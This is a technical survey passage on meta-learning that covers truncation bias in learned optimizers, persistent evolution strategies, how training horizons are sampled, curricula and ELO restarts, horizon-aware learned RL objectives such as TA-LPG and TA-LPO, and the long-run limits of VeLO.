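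The best schedule starts with a high learning rate and ends with a low one. A learner that trains at 0.5 for 900 steps and at 0.02 for the last 100 ends with a loss of about 0.008, because the high rate removes almost all the error in the shallow direction and the low rate then removes most of the noise in the steep direction. Lowering the learning rate nearly always reduces the loss quickly in this way, so an outer loop that optimizes over short runs lowers it far too early.

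Wu's team ran the same comparison with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, this time also adjusting momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Choosing the settings at each step that gave the lowest loss after the next one led to a final loss of 63.86, while the best constant settings led to 42.19. A schedule fitted to the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. This schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

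The bias needs both noise and uneven curvature, and ordinary network training has both. Without noise, the step-by-step choice matched the fitted schedule. With noise but the same curvature in every direction, and no momentum, the step-by-step choice is provably the best for any horizon. Wu and colleagues suggest that large batches, or an optimizer that evens out the curvature, might make short horizons safe, but they did not show that existing methods reduce the noise or even out the curvature enough.

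They also tested real networks. On MNIST they fitted the starting rate $\eta_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ of the schedule

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{(1 + t/5000)^\beta}$$

to horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best $\beta$ for 100 steps was more than 100 times the best for 20,000. When the researchers ran all the schedules for 20,000 steps, the one fitted to 100 steps ended with over 1,000 times the training loss of the one fitted to the full length. The gap in classification errors was less dramatic, though the network with the 100-step schedule was clearly undertrained. Because the team computed exact derivatives and repeated the fitting until it had converged, the short objective is to blame here, and a better outer optimizer would not have helped.

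Adjusting the learning rate during a single run by looking five steps ahead failed in the same way, with the rate quickly falling to almost zero from every starting value. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise from the forecast, but the chosen rates were then so large that training became unstable.

All these experiments shortened the horizon itself. Cutting a long run into short windows lets the rule see the later stages, but it can still give the outer loop the wrong gradients. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) tested this by meta-training only Adam's learning rate on a small MNIST network, with backpropagation through windows of different lengths. The rate started at 0.001, close to the best value. With very short windows, the outer loop lowered it and made the results worse. The sum of the gradients from all the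 windows was anti-correlated with the true gradient.

The cautious rate in the table is better for 40 steps, so a rule trained with $N = 40$ has specialized correctly, and only a longer horizon will change it. But when $N$ is 1,000 and $K$ is 40, the cautious rate is bad by the outer loop's own objective. The outer loop chooses it because of an error in estimating the gradient, which a better estimate can fix.

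### Persistent evolution strategies

Plain evolution strategies avoid backpropagation, but they inherit the same bias when they work in windows. They perturb $\phi$, watch the loss for $K$ steps and credit the perturbation with that loss alone. Whatever the perturbation does to later windows goes unrecorded. Persistent evolution strategies, the method of Vicol and colleagues, keep the record:

1. Start several copies of the run, each with its own learner and a running total $\xi$ set to zero.
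2. In every window, draw new noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each copy, and let the rule with meta-parameters $\phi + \epsilon$ train that copy's learner for $K$ steps.
3. Add $\epsilon$ to the copy's running total $\xi$.
4. Multiply the copy's loss in this window by $\xi$, average over the copies, divide by $\sigma^2$, and use the result as the gradient for an update of $\phi$.
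5. Go on to the next window from where each learner now stands. At the end of the run, start new learners and reset the totals.

For $P$ copies, the estimate from window $t$ is

$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{P\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \xi_t^{(i)} L_t^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_t^{(i)} = \epsilon_1^{(i)} + \dots + \epsilon_t^{(i)}$$

The biased version has $\epsilon_t^{(i)}$ in place of $\xi_t^{(i)}$ and is otherwise almost the same.

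Suppose a run has two windows and $\phi$ is a single number that sets the step size. Raising $\phi$ in window 1 raises the loss there by 1 unit but lowers the loss in window 2 by 3, because the learner starts that window from a better point. Raising it in window 2 raises the loss there by 1. The true effect of raising $\phi$ in both windows is $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, so larger steps are better. The biased method counts only the effect of each window's noise on that window's own loss, which adds up to $1 + 1 = 2$, so it makes the steps smaller. Using the running total also multiplies the loss in window 2 by the noise from window 1, which adds the missing $-3$ and gives the correct total of $-1$.

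Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for a smoothed version of the objective, and for the true objective when the loss is quadratic. They repeated the MNIST experiment with Wu's schedule, a horizon of 5,000 steps and windows of 10 or 100. Plain evolution strategies converged to a poor schedule, while the persistent version reached the right one. They then meta-trained a learned optimizer on a small CIFAR-10 network with $N = 1{,}000$ and windows of only 4 steps. Persistent evolution strategies reached lower losses, and the results varied less between starting points. The researchers scored both optimizers on the task and horizon used in meta-training, so the experiment compares how well the two methods find a rule for that horizon and doesn't test those rules on other tasks or horizons.

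The drawback is noise in the estimate. The running total is a sum of independent draws, so its variance after $t$ windows is $t\sigma^2$, and later losses are multiplied by random numbers that tend to be larger. The variance of the whole estimate grows with the number of windows if the gradients in different windows are unrelated, but if they are identical, cutting the run into more windows can reduce it, because each window contributes a fresh perturbation. To see which case is more realistic, Vicol's team trained a tiny language model on a fixed text of 10,000 characters and varied the number of windows from 1 to 10,000. The variance fell at first and then rose linearly.

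More copies reduce the noise but need more computation, and each copy must store its own learner and running total. Pairing each perturbation with its negative also reduces the noise a great deal. Adding the backpropagated gradient of the latest window, which requires a differentiable loss, cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100 in the language-model test.

A subtler error arises because the outer loop changes $\phi$ during the run, while the proof assumes that $\phi$ stays fixed from start to finish. By step 900, the learner's state is partly the result of older versions of the rule. Vicol and colleagues call this dependence hysteresis and note that it affects every method that updates mid-run. Small outer-loop steps keep the error down but slow meta-training.

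### How long a run to sample

Even an unbiased gradient for horizon $N$ contains no information about step $N+1$. Removing truncation bias helps the outer loop optimize its objective over those $N$ steps, which makes the choice of $N$ more important.

Most recent work draws a new $N$ for every run. If all runs have the same length, a rule can learn a fixed schedule, such as shrinking its steps just before step 2,000. If the length varies and the rule doesn't receive it as an input, the rule has to keep the learner's performance reasonable at every point where the run might stop. This compromise can make the rule perform worse at a given length than one trained only for that length.

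Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, randomized both lengths. The number of windows $M$ and the number of steps $K$ in a window were

$$M = 1 + E_{50}, \qquad K = 50 + E_{200}$$

where $E_s$ is a draw from an exponential distribution with mean $s$. An average run has 51 windows of 250 steps, or about 12,750 steps, and about one run in twenty has more than 150 windows. The paper calls this distribution heavy-tailed. Statisticians would keep the term for distributions that fall off more slowly than an exponential, but occasional runs are certainly much longer than the average.

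The optimizer was meta-trained on small artificial problems, none of which involved a neural network. It still trained two large ImageNet classifiers about as well as tuned conventional optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but then stopped making progress. On one of them, Inception V3, the loss levelled off at about 6.5, compared with 6.9 for guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Progress stopped at roughly the length of an average meta-training run, so the optimizer may have overfit to that length. However, the networks were also far larger than anything in meta-training, and the test can't separate the two causes.

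The optimizer may also learn less from a long training run than the run's length suggests. Wichrowska's team noticed that the optimizer often solved a small problem almost exactly early in the run, so it learned little from the remaining steps. Anyone who increases $N$ on toy tasks faces this problem, because if a task takes 500 steps to solve, a 10,000-step run has 9,500 steps from which the optimizer learns little. In a later version, the team added a little random noise to the learner's parameters at every step, which keeps moving them away from the solution, so the optimizer has to keep correcting them.

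Log-uniform sampling is now more common. It draws $N$ between two limits with density

$$p(N) = \frac{1}{N\,\ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})}$$

so that every doubling of the length is equally likely. Moudgil and colleagues used limits of 100 and 2,000 for Celo2. The average run then has 634 steps, less than a third of the maximum, which saves a lot of computation. But every run includes the early steps and few include the late ones. From the formula, the first 100 steps take up about 16% of all practice, and the whole second half, from step 1,000 to 2,000, also gets about 16%.

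Raising the maximum length of the training runs takes a lot of compute and doesn't guarantee success. VeLO was meta-trained on runs of 200,000 steps, according to Moudgil's team, and its results on large tasks were still disappointing. Celo2 worked with runs one hundredth as long, but people set its learning-rate schedule by hand, so it had less to learn about timing and needed less training for it.

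### Starting short and growing

A curriculum of run lengths spends its early computation on short runs, when the rule is still too poor to survive long ones. In a simple version, the horizon of run number $j$ is

$$N_j = \min\left(N_{\max},\; N_{\text{init}} + \left\lfloor \frac{j}{J} \right\rfloor \Delta\right)$$

so it grows by $\Delta$ steps after every $J$ runs until it reaches the maximum.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, use validation loss to decide when to lengthen the runs. The runs start at 100 steps, increase to 200, 500 and 1,000, and then grow by 500 at a time. The rule is always validated at the next length up, so a rule trained on 100 steps is validated on 200. At each length, meta-training lasts for at least three periods of 100 runs and continues as long as the latest period gives the best validation loss so far.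 Then the length increases. If three periods at a new length fail to improve on the rule from the previous length, meta-training stops and the earlier rule is the final result.

Validating on longer runs is an easy safeguard, and another of Chen's experiments shows why it is needed. The team meta-trained the LSTM optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues on runs of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 steps, saved versions along the way, and tested each version on the same digit network in runs of 10,000 steps. Beyond a certain point, further meta-training made the long runs worse, and some diverged. This happened less often when the training runs were longer. The tasks were the same in training and testing, so the optimizer was overfitting to the length of its training runs, and stopping meta-training earlier would have helped.

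The best fixed-length version came from 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The curriculum clearly beat it with less than a fourteenth of the training iterations. Chen and colleagues credit the curriculum with reducing truncation bias, but their window stayed at 20 steps, so each gradient still covered only 20 steps. The improvement seems more likely to have come from practice on learners in later stages of training.

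They combined the curriculum with imitation. In a random share of the runs, a hand-designed optimizer (Adam, Adagrad or plain gradient descent) trains the learner, and the outer loop adjusts the learned rule to reproduce that optimizer's updates. The curriculum helped more on networks like the one used in meta-training, and imitation helped more on convolutional networks, which were not used in meta-training. With both, the 2016 optimizer outperformed RNNprop and Wichrowska's optimizer on all five test problems, although it had originally failed to converge in 10,000 steps even on its own training task. It also beat tuned versions of Adam, RMSProp and gradient descent on the two problems where the team compared them. All five problems used small networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

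### Restarting from where the rule gets stuck

A curriculum still begins every run with an untrained learner. Training the rule on step 9,000 therefore requires running the 8,999 steps before it, even though the rule may already work well on most of them. Huang and colleagues' Efficient Long-Horizon Learning (ELO) method avoids much of this repetition by saving a partly trained learner and continuing from it.

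At the start of a practice run, ELO takes the saved learner with probability 0.8 and a new one otherwise. The run then lasts between 100 and 2,000 further steps. Afterwards ELO looks for the step $n$ with the greatest progress,

$$V_n = \ell_0 - \ell_n$$

where $\ell_n$ is the learner's loss after $n$ steps of this run. This is the point of lowest loss, after which the learner either stagnated or got worse. ELO saves the learner as it was at that step, and by default keeps only the latest one, so that the saved state doesn't go stale.

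Since the next run will probably continue from there, training repeatedly covers the point where the rule last had trouble. Several short runs can also join into a very long one. The furthest step that any learner reached was 5,153 with a restart probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with a probability of 0.9, though no single run was longer than 2,000 steps.

ELO estimates its gradients with persistent evolution strategies, and Huang and colleagues argue that these estimates stay unbiased as long as the running totals are saved along with the learner. Their proof treats the saved step as fixed, but in practice the step depends on how the perturbed run turned out, and $\phi$ has changed since the save, so the guarantee probably holds only approximately.

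Restarts have an obvious danger. Early in meta-training the rule is bad, and ELO keeps sending it to the hardest part of the run. An expert optimizer therefore does most of the work at first. Let $\alpha$ rise steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of meta-training. At every step the expert and the learned rule each propose new parameters for the learner, and the learner moves to a weighted average:

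$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{expert}} + \alpha\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{rule}}$$

The outer loss changes over in the same way, from imitating the expert to doing well on the task:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitate}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

At the beginning, the learner follows the expert entirely, so the task loss gives no information about the learned rule and imitation is the only training signal. By the end, the expert has no influence, so the rule can outperform it. The imitation loss weights the direction of the update by 0.7 and its size by 0.3, which worked better than penalizing the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's updates.

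Huang's team removed the two parts in turn, using a basic learned optimizer called small_fc, a small network that computes the update for each parameter separately. Restarts without the expert destabilized meta-training, with much larger and noisier outer-loop gradients, and the finished optimizer trained a small language model poorly. The expert without restarts kept meta-training stable and greatly improved the result. Adding restarts to the expert improved the result again, and the advantage grew in the later steps of the test run, where one would expect practice on late stages to help.

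The main image tests trained either a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) or a convolutional network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. All the learned optimizers had been meta-trained, with the random rescaling described earlier, on the same four tasks, which used tiny images and a network with one hidden layer.

| Optimizer | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| small_fc, log-uniform runs of 100 to 2,000 steps | 32.1% | 65.3% |
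| small_fc, growing runs of up to 10,000 steps, with imitation | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| small_fc with ELO | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| AdamW | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Celo2 | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.4% | 76.1% |

AdamW is Adam with weight decay. The curriculum baseline follows Chen and colleagues. The team also tried letting the curriculum grow to 30,000 steps, but training was more stable and gave better results with a limit of 10,000.

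Changing how the run length was set took small_fc from useless to slightly better than AdamW on the vision transformer, with the same design and tasks. Some of that improvement came from imitation, which the plain version lacked. But ELO also beat the curriculum baseline, which included a different form of imitation, by 7.5 points. On ResNet-50, the plain version did much less badly over the same 50,000 steps, so the damage from short practice runs evidently also depends on the network being trained.

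ELO improved Celo2 by only about half a point or less, though Celo2 was already better than small_fc with ELO. Celo2's design prevents many of the bad updates that small_fc has to learn to avoid, so long training has less to correct. The results provide little evidence on whether ELO can train an update rule to adjust its own step sizes during a run, because all the optimizers in the table used a standard schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of the run, with a peak rate that the researchers tuned.

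Meta-training small_fc on one H100 GPU took 4 hours and 23 minutes with ELO, a modest increase from 3 hours and 14 minutes without it.

On language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. These comparisons slightly favour ELO because the team had used the smaller model to choose the expert and the form of the imitation loss, and the larger one to choose the restart probability. The best restart probability also varied between tests. A value of 0.1 gave the lowest loss in a 10,000-step image task, while high values worked better in the 19,000-step language run.

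On the language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss. Celo2 with ELO did much better than plain Celo2 but worse than Muon. All three language models trained for between 18,000 and 19,300 steps, so the length of the run doesn't explain the change. The models did differ in size, and this one was hundreds of thousands of times larger than the networks in meta-training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than good hand-designed ones do.

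## Telling the rule how much time it has

A rule with no input indicating when a run will end has to treat short and long runs alike. Step 1,000 may be halfway through one run and only 1% of the way through another, but if the two learners have developed identically up to that point, the rule receives the same inputs and makes the same update in both. Meta-training on many run lengths can therefore at best produce a good compromise between them.

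The model from the previous section, with one steep and one shallow direction, gives an idea of how much the compromise raises the loss. Suppose the learning rate again starts at 0.5 and drops once, to 0.02, so the only choice is when to drop it. The losses below are calculated from the model's formula, not measured in experiments.

| Rate drops after | Final loss of a 300-step run | Final loss of a 1,000-step run |
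|---|---|---|
| 230 steps | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 280 steps | 0.107 | 0.028 |
| 800 steps | 0.191 | 0.005 |

Dropping the rate after 230 steps is about the best choice for the short run, and dropping it after 800 is about the best for the long one. If the rule is given the run length, it can use the drop point that suits each run. Otherwise it has to use the same row of the table for both, and the middle row is worse than the best choice at both lengths. Observing the learner more closely wouldn't help, because nothing in the first 230 steps shows where the run will stop.

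### The extra inputs

A few months after GROOVE, Jackson and colleagues gave this information to two learned reinforcement-learning objectives. Let $n$ be the number of interactions the agent has had with its environment so far, and $N$ the number it will have in total. The new version of Learned Policy Gradient, TA-LPG (the TA stands for "temporally adaptive"), receives two numbers in addition to its usual inputs:

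$$\frac{n}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \log N$$

The original rule can't distinguish step 1,000 of a 2,000-step run from step 1,000 of a 100,000-step run. In the shorter run, the fraction of training completed is 0.5 and the natural log of the total number of steps is 7.6. In the longer run, these values are 0.01 and 11.5.

The fraction $n/N$ alone doesn't determine how many steps remain. It is 0.5 halfway through either run, but an agent at that point has 1,000 steps left in the short run and 50,000 in the long one. The number of steps left can be calculated from $n/N$ and the second input, $\log N$, together. The logarithm keeps the second input in a manageable range, since $N$ has no upper limit.

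The other rule, Learned Policy Optimisation (2022), is narrower in scope. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms limit how much the agent's policy can change in one round of updates, because the experience used for those updates was collected with the old policy. Learned Policy Optimisation uses a small neural network to compute a penalty for changing the policy. The network's inputs depend on the ratio $p$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and on the action's advantage $A$, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average.

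The theory behind the rule requires the penalty to vanish when the policy hasn't changed. The original network ensures this because all eight of its inputs are zero at $p = 1$. Adding $n/N$ as a separate input would break that guarantee, so Jackson's team multiplied it by the existing inputs $x$:

$$x_{\text{TA}} = \left[x,\ \frac{n}{N}\,x\right]$$

The second half of the list is zero at the start of a run and a copy of the first half at the end. At step 1,000, its values are 50% as large as those in the first half in the 2,000-step run and 1% as large in the 100,000-step run.

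The new version, TA-LPO, does not receive $\log N$. It was meta-trained at only one horizon, so $\log N$ would have been constant. TA-LPO can therefore scale one schedule to runs of any length, but it can't use different schedules for short and long runs.

### Results on new horizons and environments

Jackson's team meta-trained TA-LPG on randomly generated grid worlds whose horizons varied from task to task, using evolution strategies over the agent's whole lifetime. They meta-trained the original Learned Policy Gradient the same way, so the comparison tests the effect of TA-LPG's extra inputs, not of a different outer loop.

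The researchers tested both rules on grid worlds held out from meta-training and on Minigrid, a separate suite of grid-based tasks. For each task they trained agents over a range of horizons and averaged the results over five meta-training runs and 128 test runs. The original rule behaves the same way whatever the horizon, so a single training curve shows its return at every horizon, while TA-LPG needs a new run for each one.

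TA-LPG's final return was consistently higher than the original rule's return at the same point. On the task with sparse rewards, it reached maximum performance in an eighth of the training steps the original needed. On the task with dense rewards, the gain came in long runs, where TA-LPG kept improving after the original levelled off.

An agent in a long TA-LPG run typically did worse at any given step than an agent in a shorter run, and overtook the shorter run's final score only later. The rule gives up return early in a long run to gain more by the end, which is a trade-off between horizons like the one in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit. Stopping a long run early therefore loses much of its advantage.

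The paper describes the results as generalization to unseen horizons. Because meta-training varied the horizon, the results are stronger evidence that the rule adjusts to different run lengths than that it would work on runs far longer than any in meta-training.

To test whether timing information helps in unfamiliar environments, the researchers meta-trained TA-LPO on one game, the Min-Atar version of Space Invaders, with a fixed horizon of 10 million steps. They then used it to train agents on the other Min-Atar games and on Brax, a suite of simulated robots with continuous control. The Brax runs lasted 50 million steps, and each update used a much shorter stretch of experience.

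TA-LPO significantly outperformed both the original Learned Policy Optimisation and PPO on a wide range of tasks. It often passed PPO only towards the end of training, which the researchers take as a sign that PPO had settled on a policy too early. The tests used three random seeds per environment, a small sample for reinforcement learning, where results vary a lot between runs. The Brax tests also changed the environment, the horizon and the training settings all at once, so they can't separate the effect of a longer run on TA-LPO from the effects of the other changes.

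### What the rules learned to do

Jackson and colleagues measured how TA-LPG changes an agent's policy entropy, which is the randomness of its actions. The original rule reduced entropy on the same schedule in every run. TA-LPG reduced it more slowly in longer runs and, except at the shortest horizons, brought it to a similar minimum. Agents with more time therefore explored for longer but still finished with a fairly settled policy. A rule that isn't told the training length can only keep agents exploring enough in long runs by sacrificing performance in short ones.

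TA-LPG also made smaller updates in longer runs, and their size grew more slowly over each run.

TA-LPO changes the direction of some of its updates during a run. When an action turns out worse than expected, PPO stops lowering its probability once it has fallen by a set proportion. Early in a run, TA-LPO raises the probability again if it has fallen too far. It sets no such limit on increases for actions that turned out well, which is why the researchers call this optimistic.

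By the end of the run this pattern has reversed, and TA-LPO undoes large increases in the probability of actions that turned out well but no longer limits decreases for actions that turned out badly. Its effect on entropy also reverses, because early updates tend to make the actions the agent tried more probable and later ones tend to make them less so.

This is sensible because favouring a promising action that proves disappointing does little harm when there is time to correct the mistake, but a lot when the policy is about to become final. At the start, TA-LPO behaves much like the original Learned Policy Optimisation, which stays optimistic to the last step because nothing in its inputs shows that the run is ending.

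### Why a schedule or a meta-gradient wasn't enough

Learning to reduce its learning rate does not appear to explain TA-LPG's success. When the team gave the original Learned Policy Gradient a tuned, hand-designed learning-rate schedule, its performance did not change significantly, and TA-LPG still beat it at every horizon.

This shows that an ordinary learning-rate schedule would not have brought the same benefit. A learning rate multiplies the whole update, so it can make the agent learn faster or slower but can't change which actions an update favours. The control doesn't rule out other hand-designed schedules, such as one that acts on exploration directly through a bonus for random actions that shrinks over the run.

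The team also meta-trained TA-LPG with meta-gradients instead of evolution strategies. This version had the same inputs, but achieved lower returns at every horizon and showed no sign of adapting to $N$. Its update size varied with $n/N$, but on nearly the same schedule for every run length. The extra inputs therefore don't produce horizon-aware behaviour unless the outer loop rewards it.

Short truncation windows would explain this failure. The outer loop computed each meta-gradient over only five updates to the agent. The best way to raise the return within five updates is probably much the same whether 1,000 steps remain or 99,000, so $\log N$ is almost useless. The fraction $n/N$ can still help a little because it indicates how well trained the agent is likely to be.

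But evolution strategies differed from meta-gradients both in scoring the whole lifetime and in how they estimated the gradient, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Running evolution strategies on windows of five updates would separate the two, and persistent evolution strategies would show whether short windows are harmless once their bias is gone. Until someone runs those tests, the result counts against meta-gradients computed over short windows, as they usually are, but not against differentiation itself. Goldie and colleagues also treat the outer loop as a separate choice for each kind of learned rule, including Learned Policy Optimisation.

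### VeLO beyond its training length

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) had already given a learned optimizer timing information. Its outer loop also used evolution strategies over complete runs, the approach that worked for TA-LPG. VeLO's later trouble with long runs therefore can't be due to a missing time input or a short truncation window.

VeLO receives its position in the run as nine numbers,

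$$\tanh\left(10\left(\frac{n}{N} - s\right)\right)$$

with $s$ taking nine values from 0.03 to 1.1. Each number works like a soft switch that moves from $-1$ to 1 as the run passes the fraction $s$. At step 1,000 of a 2,000-step run, the switch for $s = 0.4$ is at 0.76. At step 1,000 of a 100,000-step run it is still at $-1.00$, and even the switch for $s = 0.03$ has only reached $-0.20$. The total length has no input of its own, though it also sets the timescales over which VeLO averages the loss.

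VeLO learned to use these inputs. When the team used it to train two small networks in runs of different lengths, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end of each run. The step sizes rose quickly at the start and fell at the end, as they do in many hand-designed schedules. In between, they increased slowly over a long period, which the team had not seen in other optimizers.

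For most of meta-training, the team drew run lengths log-uniformly between 200 and 20,000 steps, so half the runs were shorter than 2,000 steps. When they then tested VeLO on runs of up to 100,000 steps, it still worked well on some tasks, but on others the loss rose and fell in ways that suggested instability.

The nine timing inputs can't have been unusual, because $n/N$ runs from 0 to 1 in a run of any length. But at step 50,000 of 100,000, when the inputs indicate the middle of a run, VeLO has already made two and a half times as many updates as in its longest meta-training run. Information about the horizon lets a rule select among strategies it learned in meta-training, and VeLO's meta-training never included keeping a learner stable for 50,000 steps.

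The paper's appendix describes two workarounds, which the team tested on different tasks. One is to collect gradients for 10 iterations and have VeLO make one update from all of them. A run of 100,000 iterations then contains 10,000 updates, which is within the range VeLO was trained on. This made training more stable and improved the results.

This makes the long run look like a shorter one with batches 10 times as large. It suits VeLO because, on small models, VeLO could use much larger batches than Adam before its results got worse. Metz's team also increased the batch size when training a compressed image classifier, to keep the longest runs within VeLO's limit. On models with 100 million parameters, however, VeLO did worse than a tuned hand-designed optimizer at very large batch sizes.

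The other workaround is to continue meta-training on longer runs. The researchers raised the maximum from 20,000 to 200,000 steps, which slowed meta-training considerably. The longer runs removed the instability on one test task and greatly improved results on two others. In VeLO's main meta-training, the phase with longer runs also introduced larger tasks, so run length may not explain all of the finished optimizer's improvement.

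Extending the training range raised the limit but did not remove it. VeLO lost ground to hand-designed optimizers as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. The clearest case was a network that predicts the energies of crystals. VeLO did better with 46,000 steps than the existing optimizer did with 184,000, and it kept a large advantage up to about 150,000. With 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind and did worse than it had in shorter runs.

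Later results for Celo also suggest that the length of meta-training runs matters. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained it with maximum run lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps and tested each version on runs of 10,000. Results improved as the maximum length increased, and the 5,000-step version scored 1.85 on the scale where 1 matches tuned Adam. The test runs were only twice as long as that version's longest meta-training runs, a much smaller jump than VeLO's from 20,000 to 100,000 steps.

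### When the planned length changes

To use a rule that takes $N$ as an input, someone must choose $N$ before training starts. This is easy when a fixed computing budget sets the length. But people also stop runs early when progress slows, extend them when the model is still improving, or continue training later on new data.

Stopping a run early is a problem because the rule's updates are suited to a later finish. In the table at the start of this section, a schedule suited to 1,000 steps has a loss of 0.191 if the run ends at step 300, three times the loss of a schedule suited to 300. VeLO has the same weakness because its outer loop scored only the final loss. Metz and colleagues warn that the loss can level off or rise during part of a run. Someone who sees a flat curve halfway through can't tell whether training has failed or is proceeding normally.

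The team also tested four ways of extending a finished run. The table shows how each would apply to a run planned for 8,000 steps and then extended by 12,000.

| Method | Planned length given to VeLO | Range of $n/N$ in the extension | VeLO's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 8,000 | 1 to 2.5 | Kept |
| Start VeLO afresh | 12,000 | 0 to 1 | Cleared |
| Reset the step count | 12,000 | 0 to 1 | Kept |
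| Increase the planned length | 20,000 | 0.4 to 1 | Kept |

The researchers compared these methods on 620 tasks, each with 20,000 total steps and a randomly chosen end point for the first run. Continuing unchanged was the worst method in 52% of the tests, and in the examples they looked at, the loss tended to rise slowly throughout the extension. Continuing unchanged is risky because it can push the inputs outside their meta-training range. The switch for $s = 1.1$ never rose above $-0.76$ during meta-training, but it reaches 1 in an extension to 2.5 times the planned length.

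Increasing the planned length worked best, beating the other three methods in 49% of the tests. One uninterrupted run with the right length from the start beat it in only 54% of tests. So for VeLO, a wrong estimate of $N$ did limited damage when the user corrected it and the new total was within the range covered in meta-training.

Restarting VeLO was the second-worst method, although all its timing inputs were like those in meta-training. The loss often jumped at the start of the extension and then only partly recovered. The same jump appeared when VeLO took over a network that Adam had trained for 8,000 steps. In meta-training, the learner was always new and random at $n/N = 0$, so VeLO probably learned to use $n/N$ partly as a sign of the learner's state. Restarting from partly trained learners, as ELO does, might weaken that link, but ELO's experiments didn't use an optimizer that receives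 the run length.

### Leaving the schedule to people, or doing without one

Two learned optimizers from 2026 handle the horizon outside the learned part. Moudgil and colleagues built Celo2 as one component in a chain of standard operations, with weight decay and the learning rate as separate steps. In their tests of ELO, Huang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which in its basic form is

$$\eta_n = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi n}{N}\right)$$

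At step 1,000 the rate is half its peak in a 2,000-step run and 99.98% of its peak in a 100,000-step run. The schedule uses the same fraction $n/N$ as TA-LPO, so someone still has to choose $N$ in advance. The advantage is that the learned rule receives no timing input, so it can't respond badly to one in an unfamiliar situation.

Jackson's team found that a learning-rate schedule made no significant difference to Learned Policy Gradient, while Celo2 and ELO depend on one. These findings are compatible because the rules do different things. An optimizer follows gradients of a fixed loss, and much of what it needs to change over a run is its step size. A reinforcement-learning rule also affects which experience the agent collects next, and reducing the step size doesn't make an exploring agent cautious.

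A compromise is to learn adjustments to a hand-designed schedule. *Optimization as a Dynamical System* (2025) describes an earlier controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that multiplies a precomputed schedule by a learned factor. The controller's reward was based on changes in the loss, which become very small late in training, so it got little feedback on its decisions there. It was also unstable unless the factor stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, which ruled out large corrections.

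The same paper mentions schedule-free optimization, a hand-designed approach from 2024 that needs neither a preset schedule nor a stopping time. One way to do without both is to average the learner's parameters. In the model with two directions, keeping the learning rate at 0.5 and averaging the parameters over the last 100 steps gives a loss of 0.046 after 300 steps and 0.005 after 1,000. That is at least as good as the best single drop in the rate for each length. Averaging cancels most of the noise in the steep direction, so the learning rate doesn't have to drop and the rule doesn't need the length of the run as an input.

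Averaging works so well here because the loss is a simple bowl, while the loss of a real network is far less regular. Averaging also can't determine how much an agent should explore, because it can't recover the reward lost to a wrong decision.

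## Limiting what the rule can express

Besides the learning-rate schedule, designers can set other parts of the learned rule by hand. The rule's form determines which learning algorithms meta-training can choose from. A large recurrent network can represent many algorithms, perhaps including some better than any that people have designed. But it can also represent many that do equally well on the training tasks and fail on others, and the outer loop can't distinguish these from algorithms that generalize. A more restricted form excludes some of the bad algorithms, but it may also exclude the best ones. For example, a rule built to resemble PPO may be little better than PPO.

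A constraint helps a learned rule generalize when it removes an ability that the rule would otherwise use to overfit, such as storing a step size or recognizing a sensor by its position in the input. Resembling a hand-designed algorithm isn't enough. NNAdam can only adjust Adam's settings, yet it had the lowest scores in the comparison of Celo with four earlier designs.

### One objective for many agents

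An RL² network stores its behaviour and its learning rule in the same weights, so nothing stops it from memorizing what to do in each training environment. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, separated the two. Their method, MetaGenRL, learns an objective function $L_\phi$, and each agent improves its own policy by gradient descent on it:

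$$\theta' = \theta - \nabla_\theta L_\phi$$

The objective is an LSTM that reads an episode backward. At each step it receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time and two estimates of future reward. It outputs one number per step, and the objective's value is the sum of these numbers.

To improve $\phi$, MetaGenRL uses a critic $Q$, a network that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The critic learns by a standard hand-designed method. The outer loop then computes

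$$\nabla_\phi\, Q\big(s, \pi_{\theta'}(s)\big)$$

which measures how a small change in the objective would alter the critic's estimate for the updated policy $\pi_{\theta'}$. Several agents, each in its own environment, contribute gradients to the same objective.

Kirsch's team gives two reasons why separation should reduce overfitting. First, the objective is much smaller than the agent, with 15,000 parameters compared to 384,000 in the agent's policy and critic. In RL² the proportions are reversed, because a recurrent network with $n$ units has roughly $n^2$ meta-trained weights but only $n$ activations in which to store what it learns about a task. Second, the objective can influence the agent only through the gradient, so it can't choose actions or set the policy's weights directly. This makes it harder for the objective to store a solution to one environment.

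Kirsch and colleagues report that RL² overfitted, while MetaGenRL could train new agents in entirely different environments and sometimes outperformed hand-designed algorithms. This comparison can't isolate the effect of separation, because the two methods also differ in their outer loops and their use of a critic. Kirsch and colleagues also credit the form of the objective and the variety of training environments.

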